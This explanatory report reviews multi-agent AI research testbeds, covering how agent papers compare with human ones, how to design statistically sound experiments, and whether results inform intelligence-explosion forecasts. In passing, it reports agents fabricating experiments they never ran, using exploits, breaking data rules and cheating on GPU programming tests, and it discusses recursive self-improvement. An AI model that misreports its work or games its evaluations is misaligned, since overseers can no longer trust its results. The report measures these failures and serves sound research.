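The study compared the agents' papers with human research in two ways, with very different results. In the first, two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints on a ten-point scale, with authorship hidden. The agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.08 higher for keeping claims in line with the evidence. Human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance.

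Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The raters were text-only models, the kind of judge that did badly in the community's own tests, and they may have rewarded papers for describing their checks and limitations at length.

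The second comparison covered continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. It set the agents' 125 main studies on the subject against 166 human papers accepted at major conferences.

| Share of papers that | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

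Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built and offered no solution. Even when agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

The gap is large, but it overstates the difference in ability. Conference reviewers had already selected the human papers, partly for novelty, while the agents' papers had not been through a similar selection. Twenty per cent of the agents' 125 studies, or 25, introduced something new, so a conference that accepted one in five could have filled every place with them. The agents also had less reason to aim for novelty, since their community gave equal credit for negative results. A fairer comparison would include the human papers that the same conferences rejected, or put the agents' papers through the same selection.

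Agents in the community showed little sign of building long lines of work on one another's results. Chains of citations were no deeper than in a random baseline. In controlled trials, agents that saw one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Maier mentions no second community of the same size without the shared server, so the 936 studies do not show whether interaction increased or reduced the agents' output.

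### Comparing the measures

None of the available measures is sufficient for open-ended work, but they fail in different ways.

| Measure | How it can mislead | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that reproduce | Trivial or misinterpreted results reproduce too | Repeat the experiment on new data |
| Results that beat the best baseline | The baseline is weak, or agents tuned their method on the test | Have an outsider choose the baseline and hold back a test |
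| Blinded ratings | Raters reward good writing and familiar ideas | Give raters the code and logs, and include papers with known faults |
| Later reuse | Instructions and early popularity produce citations | Count only reuse that improves a held-out result |
| Recovery of withheld findings | New discoveries earn nothing | Ask experts to assess the remaining findings separately |

Better models have not yet solved the problem with ratings. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists gave 25,139 sets of ratings to ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human reviewers. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for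 a human rating, but it also inherits the raters' tastes. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and valued an idea's chance of being true more than its novelty.

Reuse is an attractive measure because agents record it automatically, but an experimenter's instructions can unintentionally cause it. Station's Supervisor asks for at least five citations in a research proposal if the archive has enough papers, and AgentRxiv's laboratories had to review five earlier agent papers. Citation counts under such rules partly measure how well agents follow instructions. Even voluntary reuse can achieve little. In the Agora run, agents kept building on one another's work for days after they had made nearly all their progress.

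The most useful measure for comparing a team with separate agents is probably how many distinct claims pass a review that includes running the code, for a given budget. A claim should count once even if five agents make it. Experts should also rate the claims, because otherwise a group could score well by proving many uninteresting ones.

### Reporting every run

The best paper from a pipeline is a best@k score, so readers need to know *k* to interpret it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports four attempts to take a research idea to a finished paper. Three failed, and the fourth led to a publication at Agents4Science. Anyone who saw only the published paper would have a much higher opinion of the system. If one attempt in four succeeds, a developer who makes ten attempts has a 94% chance of producing at least one paper.

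Reporting failures is most informative when there are many of them. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open research problems. According to Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), none of the 135 submissions met all the experts' requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check, in several cases because agents described experiments they had never run. A report on only the other 21 would have left out the main finding. GPT-6 Astra did best, but *Into the Unknown* also used it as the automated judge, so the ranking may favour it.

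Fujimura's study is an example of full reporting. Fujimura asked an agent to choose its own research question about societal problems that it could study with open data. Fujimura froze the instructions and reported five consecutive runs, four of which were preregistered. The other was a pilot, and the paper discloses that Fujimura decided to include it after seeing three of the later results. All five runs produced a complete paper. An AI reviewer from a different model family recomputed the results in every first draft and found problems of interpretation, which the agent then corrected. Other AI reviewers judged the final papers to be at or near workshop level, but they read only the text.

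In the records of 13 earlier development runs, changing one or two sentences about the research area coincided with large shifts in the agents' topics, so a team and its control group need exactly the same wording. When the instructions barely changed between two runs, the two agents had seven of 15 questions in common, although neither could see the other's work. Separate agents can therefore waste a good part of their extra attempts on duplicates. A shared list of questions already taken might prevent this with almost no overhead, and an experimenter could test it by giving the list to one group and keeping everything else the same.

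## Deciding how many runs are needed

A run with 100 cooperating agents gives one measurement of what such a team can do, however many programs the agents submit. The members read one another's work, so a good idea raises all their scores and a wrong turn can hold all of them back. If any two members' scores have a correlation of *ρ*, then the scores of *m* members carry only as much information as

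$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent scores. For 100 agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. A single team doesn't even allow an estimate of *ρ*, because one team can't show how much teams differ. The unit of observation is therefore the whole team run. A hundred agents in ten teams provide ten observations.

Published studies have few runs. Wang and colleagues ran ten or eleven teams of ten agents on each task, but at most five teams of any larger size. Park and colleagues had 20 teams per game on ARC-AGI-3, but only one in the digit-compression task. Runs are also scarce in neighbouring fields. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined 171 published results for methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, notes or software. Only six were averages over more than one run, and none came with an estimate of variance.

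Runs of the same agent on the same task can differ a great deal. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one agent with the model's randomness setting at zero. The first 93 tokens were the same. Then one run continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. These plans led to different commands, and only one of the runs solved the task.

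In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how misleading a few runs can be. They had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six combinations of agent software and language model 52 times under the same settings. When they compared two combinations that used the same model by averaging three runs from each, the worse combination came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

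### The sample-size formula

The number of runs needed in each of two groups is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs in the same group and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*.

Wang and colleagues' teams of ten had a standard deviation of 8.5 points on Graph Node Classification. For two groups of such teams, with 12 hours per agent, the formula gives:

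| Difference to detect | Teams per group | Agent-hours per group | Agent-hours for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 12 | 1,440 | 2,880 |
| 5 points | 46 | 5,520 | 11,040 |
| 2 points | 284 | 34,080 | 68,160 |

With ten teams per group, the smallest detectable difference is about 10.6 points. Detecting a five-point difference with 100-agent teams would take 55,200 agent-hours per group, even if their scores varied no more than those of ten-agent teams.

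If one group consists of separate agents, 2*σ*² becomes the sum of the two groups' variances. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution has 0.59 times the standard deviation of a single draw, so best@10 on this task has a standard deviation of about 6.9 points. Detecting a five-point gain from coordination then takes 38 teams and 38 groups of ten separate agents.

These numbers are rough because the standard deviation of 8.5 was estimated from only about ten teams. With ten runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation goes from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate, so detecting a five-point difference could require anywhere from 22 to 150 teams per group.

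Scoring the same solution repeatedly helps only a little. Zeng and colleagues split the variance into *τ*², the real differences in quality between runs, and *σ*<sub>e</sub>², the noise in each evaluation. If an experimenter scores every final solution *r* times, the variance is

$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{r}$$

Suppose the standard deviation of 8.5 points combines real differences between teams (8.0 points) with evaluation noise (2.9 points). Scoring each solution a thousand times would nearly eliminate the noise, but it would only reduce the number of teams needed from 46 to 41. Reducing the effect of the real differences on the average would require running more teams.

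### More tasks or more runs

Bjarnason and colleagues needed far fewer runs. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, nine runs per agent are enough to detect a two-point gain, and 36 are enough to detect a one-point gain. Each of their runs covered 500 software tasks, so luck on individual tasks mostly averaged out. But those runs can show only which agent is better on those 500 tasks. To generalize to other tasks, the experimenter has to treat the tasks as a sample too.

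Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the necessary formula for test questions, and it works equally well for research tasks. Suppose the true gain from cooperation varies between tasks with standard deviation *ω*. With *T* tasks and *R* runs per group on each, the average gain has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + 2\sigma^2/R}{T}}$$

Extra runs reduce only the second term. Even with unlimited runs, the error can't fall below *ω*/√*T*.

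The formula assumes a *paired* design, in which both groups work on the same tasks and the experimenter analyses the difference on each task. Pairing keeps differences in task difficulty from adding noise to the comparison. If the two groups' task scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

In Wang and colleagues' results, the estimated gain from teamwork depends heavily on which tasks are included. Across 12 tasks, ten teams of ten agents had an average gain of 27% over 100 separate agents. If those tasks are treated as a sample from a larger population, the 95% interval for that average is roughly −7% to 60%. Without the formal proof task, on which teams nearly tripled the score, the average is 12% and the interval is 2% to 22%. The 12% average is the better guide to what a team would gain on a new task.

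Related tasks provide less information than unrelated ones. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may get several questions wrong at once. *Clustered* standard errors, which allow for this, were three times as large as ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues' 12 tasks include three on GPU programming, which may provide less information than three independent tasks. The 260 results in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* come from only six benchmarks, so they may not be independent either. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements clustered and paired comparisons.

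A small change to the task can shrink a result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored their agents' finished programs on flights from the following year, and the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code. More runs on the original data would not have revealed this.

### Best runs and resampling

A figure showing the best run can be very different from one showing the average. Ten of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's 312 main runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Removing these ten runs lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770, but hardly changed the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages, which went from 0.0098 to 0.0095.

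Picking out a good result afterwards has the same effect on a smaller scale. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task on which one set-up seemed to beat another by 0.300. When the researchers repeated the runs, both scored 0.800 every time.

Resampling, or *bootstrapping*, gives a margin of error for an average without assuming a bell curve. From ten team runs, the experimenter draws ten with replacement, recomputes the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval. Each draw must be a whole team, not an individual member. To generalise to other tasks, the experimenter draws tasks first and then runs within each task.

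For best@10, the experimenter should resample individual agents and recompute the score each time. A pool of 100 agents contains about 17 trillion possible groups of ten, but they all draw on the same 100 results.

Bootstrapping does not reliably estimate the uncertainty in the best score across all runs. With ten runs, about 65% of resamples include the top run and so have the same best score, and no resample can have a higher one.

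### Counting failed runs

Some runs produce nothing that can be scored. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on nine prediction tasks, with ten two-hour runs on each. The standard version of one agent, AIDE, produced no valid submission in 17 of its 90 runs. With a shared list of known bugs and fixes, all 90 runs succeeded.

The paper's main table averages only the valid runs. By this measure, standard AIDE beats the improved version on two tasks, the same two on which standard AIDE failed most often. On one of them, standard AIDE averaged 0.969 over six valid runs, while the improved version averaged 0.967 over ten. Counting standard AIDE's four failed runs as zero would lower its average to 0.58.

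But scoring failures as zero can make a system look better on a task that measures error, where zero is a perfect score. One of the tasks, predicting the outcome of liver disease, is scored this way. When Au and colleagues counted every failure as zero in a separate comparison, standard AIDE's average error on this task dropped from 0.398 to 0.159.

A safer rule is to give a failed run the score of the program the agents started from, since the experimenter would still have that program. Experimenters should also report the number of failures alongside the average, because a method that fails less often is useful even if its successful runs are no better.

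Failures outside the agents' control need a separate rule. Wang and colleagues dropped runs killed by infrastructure faults, scored runs without a valid submission as zero, and excluded runs that used a known exploit. The definition of an infrastructure fault matters more for large teams. If each agent has a 1% chance of losing its sandbox, dropping every run with a lost sandbox would remove 1% of single-agent runs and 63% of runs with 100 agents. It is better to let the team continue without the lost agent and to repeat a run only if an outage stops the whole run. Whoever decides whether to repeat a run should not know its score.

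### A complete design

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether 20 agents do better in teams than separately. Each *block* uses 20 agents for 12 hours, or 240 agent-hours, in one of three arms:

| Arm | Result of one block |
|---|---|
| 20 independent agents | Best of the 20 |
| Four teams of five | Best of the four |
| One team of 20 | The team's result |

A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting program, and 100 means matching a strong reference solution. Suppose a pilot suggests that repeated blocks on one task have a standard deviation of 8 points, and that the true gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 6. The experimenter can afford 48 blocks per arm and has to divide them between tasks and repeats:

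| Tasks | Repeats per task | Standard error of the average gain | Smallest gain detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 3.4 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| 16 | 3 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 24 | 2 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The last column allows for the small number of tasks. The multiplier of 2.8 in the sample-size formula (1.96 + 0.84) rises to 3.0 with 16 tasks and about 4.2 with four, because the spread of the differences is hard to estimate from so few tasks.

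Sixteen tasks with three repeats is a reasonable choice. Using 24 tasks would add little precision and require eight more sealed tests. Running all three arms would take 144 blocks, or 34,560 agent-hours, a little over a third of what Wang and colleagues used. The language model would cost about $52,000 at their usual price per agent.

The experimenter writes down these rules before the first run:

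- The main comparison is four teams of five against 20 independent agents. The comparisons with the team of 20 are secondary.
- All arms get the same model, starting program, tools and budget in money, and the same instructions apart from those about teammates.
- The three arms of a repeat run at the same time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran two models a day apart and could not rule out that the hosted service had changed in between.
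- Each block's solution goes through the checking procedure described earlier, including the sealed test. A block with no valid solution scores 0.
- For each task, the experimenter averages the three repeats in each arm and subtracts. The analysis uses the resulting 16 differences.
- The report labels every other comparison as exploratory.

Last, the experimenter must decide what result would count against a coordination gain. Suppose the experimenter considers any gain under five points too small to matter. With 16 tasks, the 95% interval extends about 4.7 points on either side of the average. An average gain of 6 points gives an interval of 1.3 to 10.7, which is evidence that teams help. An average of 0 gives −4.7 to 4.7, which is evidence against a gain of five points or more. An average of 3 gives −1.7 to 7.7, which is inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and gains above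 five points.

If teams have no advantage, this design has only about a 55% chance of ruling out a five-point gain. An experimenter who expects to find no advantage should therefore include more tasks.

### Pilots and early stopping

The pilot that uses the fewest agent-hours runs only separate agents. Running five on each of 24 candidate tasks takes 1,440 agent-hours, about 4% of the main budget. The experimenter can then discard tasks on which agents nearly always fail or already score close to the maximum. Choosing tasks because teams did well on them in a pilot would bias the sample towards tasks that suit teams. Next, the experimenter can run a few blocks of every arm on two or three of the remaining tasks to test the software and get a rough idea of the spread. None of the pilot scores should go into the final analysis.

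Stopping the main experiment as soon as the result looks significant can save expensive blocks, but it raises the chance of a false alarm. If the experimenter tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14%. A standard remedy, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, sets a much stricter threshold for early tests. With one early test halfway through, after eight tasks, the experimenter stops only if the *p*-value is below about 0.005, and otherwise tests at about 0.048 at the end.

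Stopping the experiment when the teams are clearly not going to win doesn't increase false alarms, though it occasionally misses a real gain. Ending individual runs early is riskier, because a rule that ends a run after an hour without improvement could stop a slow-starting team just before it overtakes the separate agents.

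## What a testbed result says about automated AI research

People who forecast AI progress want to know how much faster research goes when a company can run thousands of AI agents as researchers. Many of their models estimate this with a formula from growth economics, which includes a parameter, λ, that a testbed could in principle measure.

### The number forecasters want

In the 1990s the economist Charles Jones proposed that the growth of technology depends on the number of researchers and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. If *A* is the level of technology and *R* the number of researchers, one version of the formula is

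$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where *c* is a constant and *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, it adds only 41%, because some of the extra people duplicate work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

In models of AI research, *A* is the quality of the algorithms. Once agents do all the research, better algorithms let a company run more agents on the same chips. In the simplest case, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*<sup>λ−*β*</sup>. If λ is larger than *β*, progress keeps accelerating, which forecasters call an *intelligence explosion*.

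When technology has grown at a steady rate, the ratio λ/*β* equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it can be calculated from past growth. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but the amount of acceleration also depends on λ itself. With a ratio of 1.5, each doubling of algorithm quality raises the growth rate by 8% if λ is 0.35 and by 18% if λ is 0.7. A sudden hundredfold increase in researchers would make progress 5 times as fast with the lower λ and 25 times as fast with the higher one.

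### From a speedup to λ

The formula implies that *N* agents make progress *N*<sup>λ</sup> times as fast as one agent at every level of *A*. They therefore reach a fixed target *N*<sup>λ</sup> times as soon, and the time-to-target speedup *S* gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln S}{\ln N}$$

If 100 agents reach the target five times as fast as one, λ is ln 5 / ln 100, or 0.35.

The target has to be the same for every group, because in a fixed period a larger group gets further and runs into harder problems, so its result reflects both λ and β. Trammell (2026) warns in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that experiments must separate these two kinds of diminishing returns.

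Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. A team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each agent therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. That gives a λ of 0.5. Ord also estimates that using ten times as many agents has the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which corresponds to a λ of 0.48 to 0.70. He had hoped for a lower number, because it would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

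Four agents are a weak basis for such an estimate. A true speedup between 1.5 and 3 would put λ between 0.29 and 0.79. With 100 agents, an error of the same size in the speedup would change λ by less than 0.1. Ord's halved time also comes from counting tokens, so it leaves out any time agents spend waiting for experiments or for one another.

A single λ may not hold for all group sizes anyway. Under Amdahl's law, a job that is 90% divisible gives these values:

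| Agents | Speedup | λ compared with one agent | λ for the latest tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

A forecaster who measured λ with ten agents and applied it to 1,000 would expect a speedup of about 145 instead of 9.9.

Trammell argues that standard growth models are wrong to let any number of researchers work in parallel. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. A million agents also have to find a million useful things to do and combine the results.

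How many researchers can usefully work at once depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, such as software for coordinating teams of agents. If it improves at least as quickly as research effort grows, the standard forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion happens later. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. A λ measured with today's forums and shared folders could therefore be out of date within a year or two.

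### Why other results do not fit the formula

Most studies of agent teams report something other than a speedup. On Graph Node Classification, matching the average team of ten would take about 55 separate agents. This doesn't imply a λ of ln 55 / ln 10 = 1.74, because λ compares how long a group and one agent need, and the 55 agents and the team all worked for the same 12 hours. A lone agent on this task gained less than a point in its last six hours, so it might never match the team.

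A best@k multiplier also measures something different, because it compares a team with separate agents, which have a λ of their own. On a task that needs one lucky discovery, *N* agents that never communicate can be *N* times as fast as one, so their λ can be 1 even though their coordination gain is zero.

Score gains have no fixed relation to speed, so a λ calculated from them depends on how the score is expressed. On the same task, the average team of ten scored 79.0 and the average lone agent 52.1, a ratio of 1.52, which would make λ 0.18. If the same scores are expressed as distances from the maximum of 100, they become 21.0 and 47.9, the ratio is 2.28, and λ is 0.36.

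An experimenter can convert a team's score into a speedup by looking up how long a lone agent takes to reach it. In ByteDance's EdgeBench experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours and 49.8 after eight. A team of four that reached 49.8 in two hours would have raised the score by only 28%, but it would have worked four times as fast, so λ would be 1.

### Differences between a testbed and a laboratory

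A fast scorer makes the estimate of λ too high. When a training job takes five minutes, a team learns almost immediately which idea to copy and spends little time waiting. But in a laboratory, 100 agents that need the result of a month-long training run wait as long as one agent would. Short tasks bias the estimate downward, because teams start slowly and a lone agent may finish an easy task before a team has agreed who does what.

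Using small models also raises the estimate. Their experiments take little enough compute that every agent can run its own, whereas a test on a large model can take up a good part of a company's chips.

Scarce experiment compute is probably the most serious problem. Suppose research effort is proportional to the square root of the number of agents times the amount of hardware. If a testbed gives each of 100 agents its own GPU and finds a speedup of 25, the same 100 agents sharing one GPU would be only five times as fast as a single agent, and λ would fall from 0.7 to 0.35. Better algorithms let a company run more agents on its existing chips but don't give it more chips, so a testbed that adds a GPU with every agent would overstate the speedup. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that some experiments need, which offsets part of this bias. A testbed with fewer GPUs per agent than a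 real laboratory would understate the speedup.

Figures from OpenAI suggest how large the effect could be. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that the company's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This does not show that hardware was the constraint, because some of the extra tokens may have gone into better experiments or other work. Google DeepMind researchers quoted by Clark also expect physical resources and empirical validation to limit AI scientists more than a shortage of promising ideas will.

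Giving the agents a problem biases the measured λ in two opposite directions. A thousand agents on one task get in each other's way more than they would in a laboratory with a hundred open questions, which makes λ too low. But λ is also too high because the experimenter has already found a question worth answering, and agents that choose their own questions have so far produced much less novel work than people do.

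Finally, an improvement may disappear at a larger scale. Such improvements inflate results for both single agents and large groups, so they raise λ only if they inflate the large groups' results more. They probably do, because a large group picks its winner from more candidates and so benefits more from luck.

### Evidence on transfer

The nine agents worked on training a strong model with a weaker model's labels. According to Anthropic, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability, compared with 23% for the baseline that human researchers had tuned. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production. In its technical account of the experiment, Anthropic concludes that the main difficulty is moving away from having and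 testing ideas and toward designing evaluations that agents can work on without overfitting.

Agents had more success in a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a model for about half an hour on one GPU. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had at most eight hours each.

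These results are encouraging for problems that already have good benchmarks. However, a factor of 4.7 is small compared with the gap between a model that trains on one GPU and a leading commercial model. The study also compares the agents' best methods with human work done in a day or less, which provides little evidence of what the researchers could do in a month.

Weco AI, which develops the AIDE search program, tested transfer more broadly in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. One agent repeatedly rewrote the code that controls how another agent searches, what it remembers and how it checks its work. Each rewritten agent then worked on the same machine-learning and optimisation tasks, with the same amount of money to spend. A rewrite was kept only if it raised the average score on data that the rewritten agent had never seen.

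Over eight days, seven of 99 proposed rewrites were kept, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. One change made the agent pursue several strategies at once instead of always refining its best program. Another replaced the agent's full history with a short summary, which made prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left money for more attempts.

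The final agent matched or beat the staff's agent on all four benchmarks that weren't used to choose the rewrites, including one on improving a weather model, which was unlike any of the original tasks. Its scores were therefore not just due to luck or overfitting, although a version from halfway through the run beat it on two of the four. When writing GPU programs, the final agent cheated in 32% of 38 test cases, compared with 55% for the agent Weco started from. The staff's agent cheated in 39%, only three more cases than the final agent.

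All four benchmarks still have fast scorers and fixed goals, so the gains carried over from one set of testbeds to another. Each rewritten agent also worked alone, so the experiment provides no estimate of λ. It is evidence that research can be sped up by improving artificial researchers instead of adding more.

Whether that route leads to an intelligence explosion depends on whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents. Weco had the halfway version do the rewriting in three new runs and the staff's agent do it in three others. The final scores averaged 0.780 with the halfway version and 0.782 with the staff's agent. The runs with the halfway version got close to their final level after about 20 rounds instead of 40, but three runs each are too few to tell whether it is faster. Weco calls the result inconclusive and says that a decisive test would cost too much.

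### The argument that large groups add little

Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that groups of agents finish many tasks sooner but doubts that they can solve much harder problems than one agent can. Naam argues that in the experiments so far, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. Even a billion copies of today's models might not keep making the breakthroughs that an intelligence explosion would require. Naam also estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

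If agents' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 separate agents would score 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a billion only about 6.1. Putting more agents on one team does not obviously help, since ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them. In a growth model with a λ of 0.35, by contrast, a billion agents work about 1,400 times as fast as one.

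Naam plots curves from experiments and from growth models on the same chart, measuring each in units of its own gain from one to ten agents. The experimental curves are almost flat by comparison, but the chart treats scores as if they were speeds. Suppose a lone agent gains the same number of points each time its working time increases tenfold. A billion agents that worked together perfectly (λ = 1) would be a billion times as fast but gain only nine of Naam's units, so the chart would still show a huge gap.

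Naam's argument is harder to dismiss for problems that one agent would never solve, however long it worked. The best evidence against it here comes from teams that succeeded where agents working alone failed. Most teams of five finished the puzzle game LP85, which no separate agent with a normal budget did, and teams of ten nearly tripled the separate agents' best score on the formal proof. These results show that cooperation can extend what agents can solve, but they come from small teams on a few favourable tasks and don't show that the effect continues to 1,000 agents or a billion.

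Naam acknowledges that the data is limited and that better ways of dividing up problems could change his conclusion. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, objects that the limits of large groups of agents may matter little while the models keep improving quickly.

### The argument that research is already speeding up

The main evidence for this view is METR's assessment of Anthropic. After 11 weeks of work, METR's evaluators estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI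 in 2027* that they also found no strong diminishing returns, contrary to what Naam would expect.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also has the same weakness as the testbeds, because it comes from tasks with clear answers.

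OpenAI's data suggest the same. The company published how well 13 of its models, before any later training, predict a fixed sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the prediction error has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. This does not mean that research is seven times as fast, because larger training runs or more suitable training data could have reduced the error without any help from automated researchers.

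Some forecasters have changed their predictions substantially in response to METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which requires a doubling, plausibly due to AI, of the earlier rate of progress.

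λ can't be inferred from any of this, because nobody knows how many researchers the AI is equivalent to. An acceleration of 1.7 fits a λ of 0.35 if AI has multiplied the effective number of researchers by 4.6, and a λ of 0.7 if it has multiplied them by 2.1. The two cases lead to very different forecasts for a company that later runs a hundred times as many agents. The acceleration could also come mostly from individual agents helping individual people, in which case Naam could be right about large groups even if METR is right about Anthropic.

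### An experiment that could settle it

The most useful measurement would be how long groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents take to reach the same difficult targets. Trammell suggests giving growing populations of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Trammell would measure progress over a fixed period, but fixed targets would keep the problem's growing difficulty from affecting the estimate.

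The experimenter should set several targets, the hardest of which would take a lone agent at least a week to reach. If Naam is right, the speedup from adding agents should shrink as the targets get harder, and going from 100 agents to 1,000 should add almost nothing. If Ord's estimate holds at this scale, 100 agents should be 10 to 25 times as fast as one, even on the hard targets.

Running the experiment once with hardware that grows with the group and once with a fixed number of GPUs would show how much of the speedup depends on extra chips. Repeating it with better coordination software would show whether λ is rising. The experimenter should also test the winning methods on a much larger model, since finding an improvement faster doesn't help a laboratory if the improvement disappears at that scale.

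Lone agents need far more time than they usually get. If 100 agents reach a target in 12 hours, one agent will need two and a half days if λ is 0.35, five days if it is 0.5 and nearly 13 days if it is 0.7. An experiment that stops every agent after 12 hours cannot distinguish these cases. If lone agents still have not reached the target after a month, the experiment does not give an exact value of λ for that task, but a team's success would be strong evidence against Naam's claim that more agents mainly add speed.
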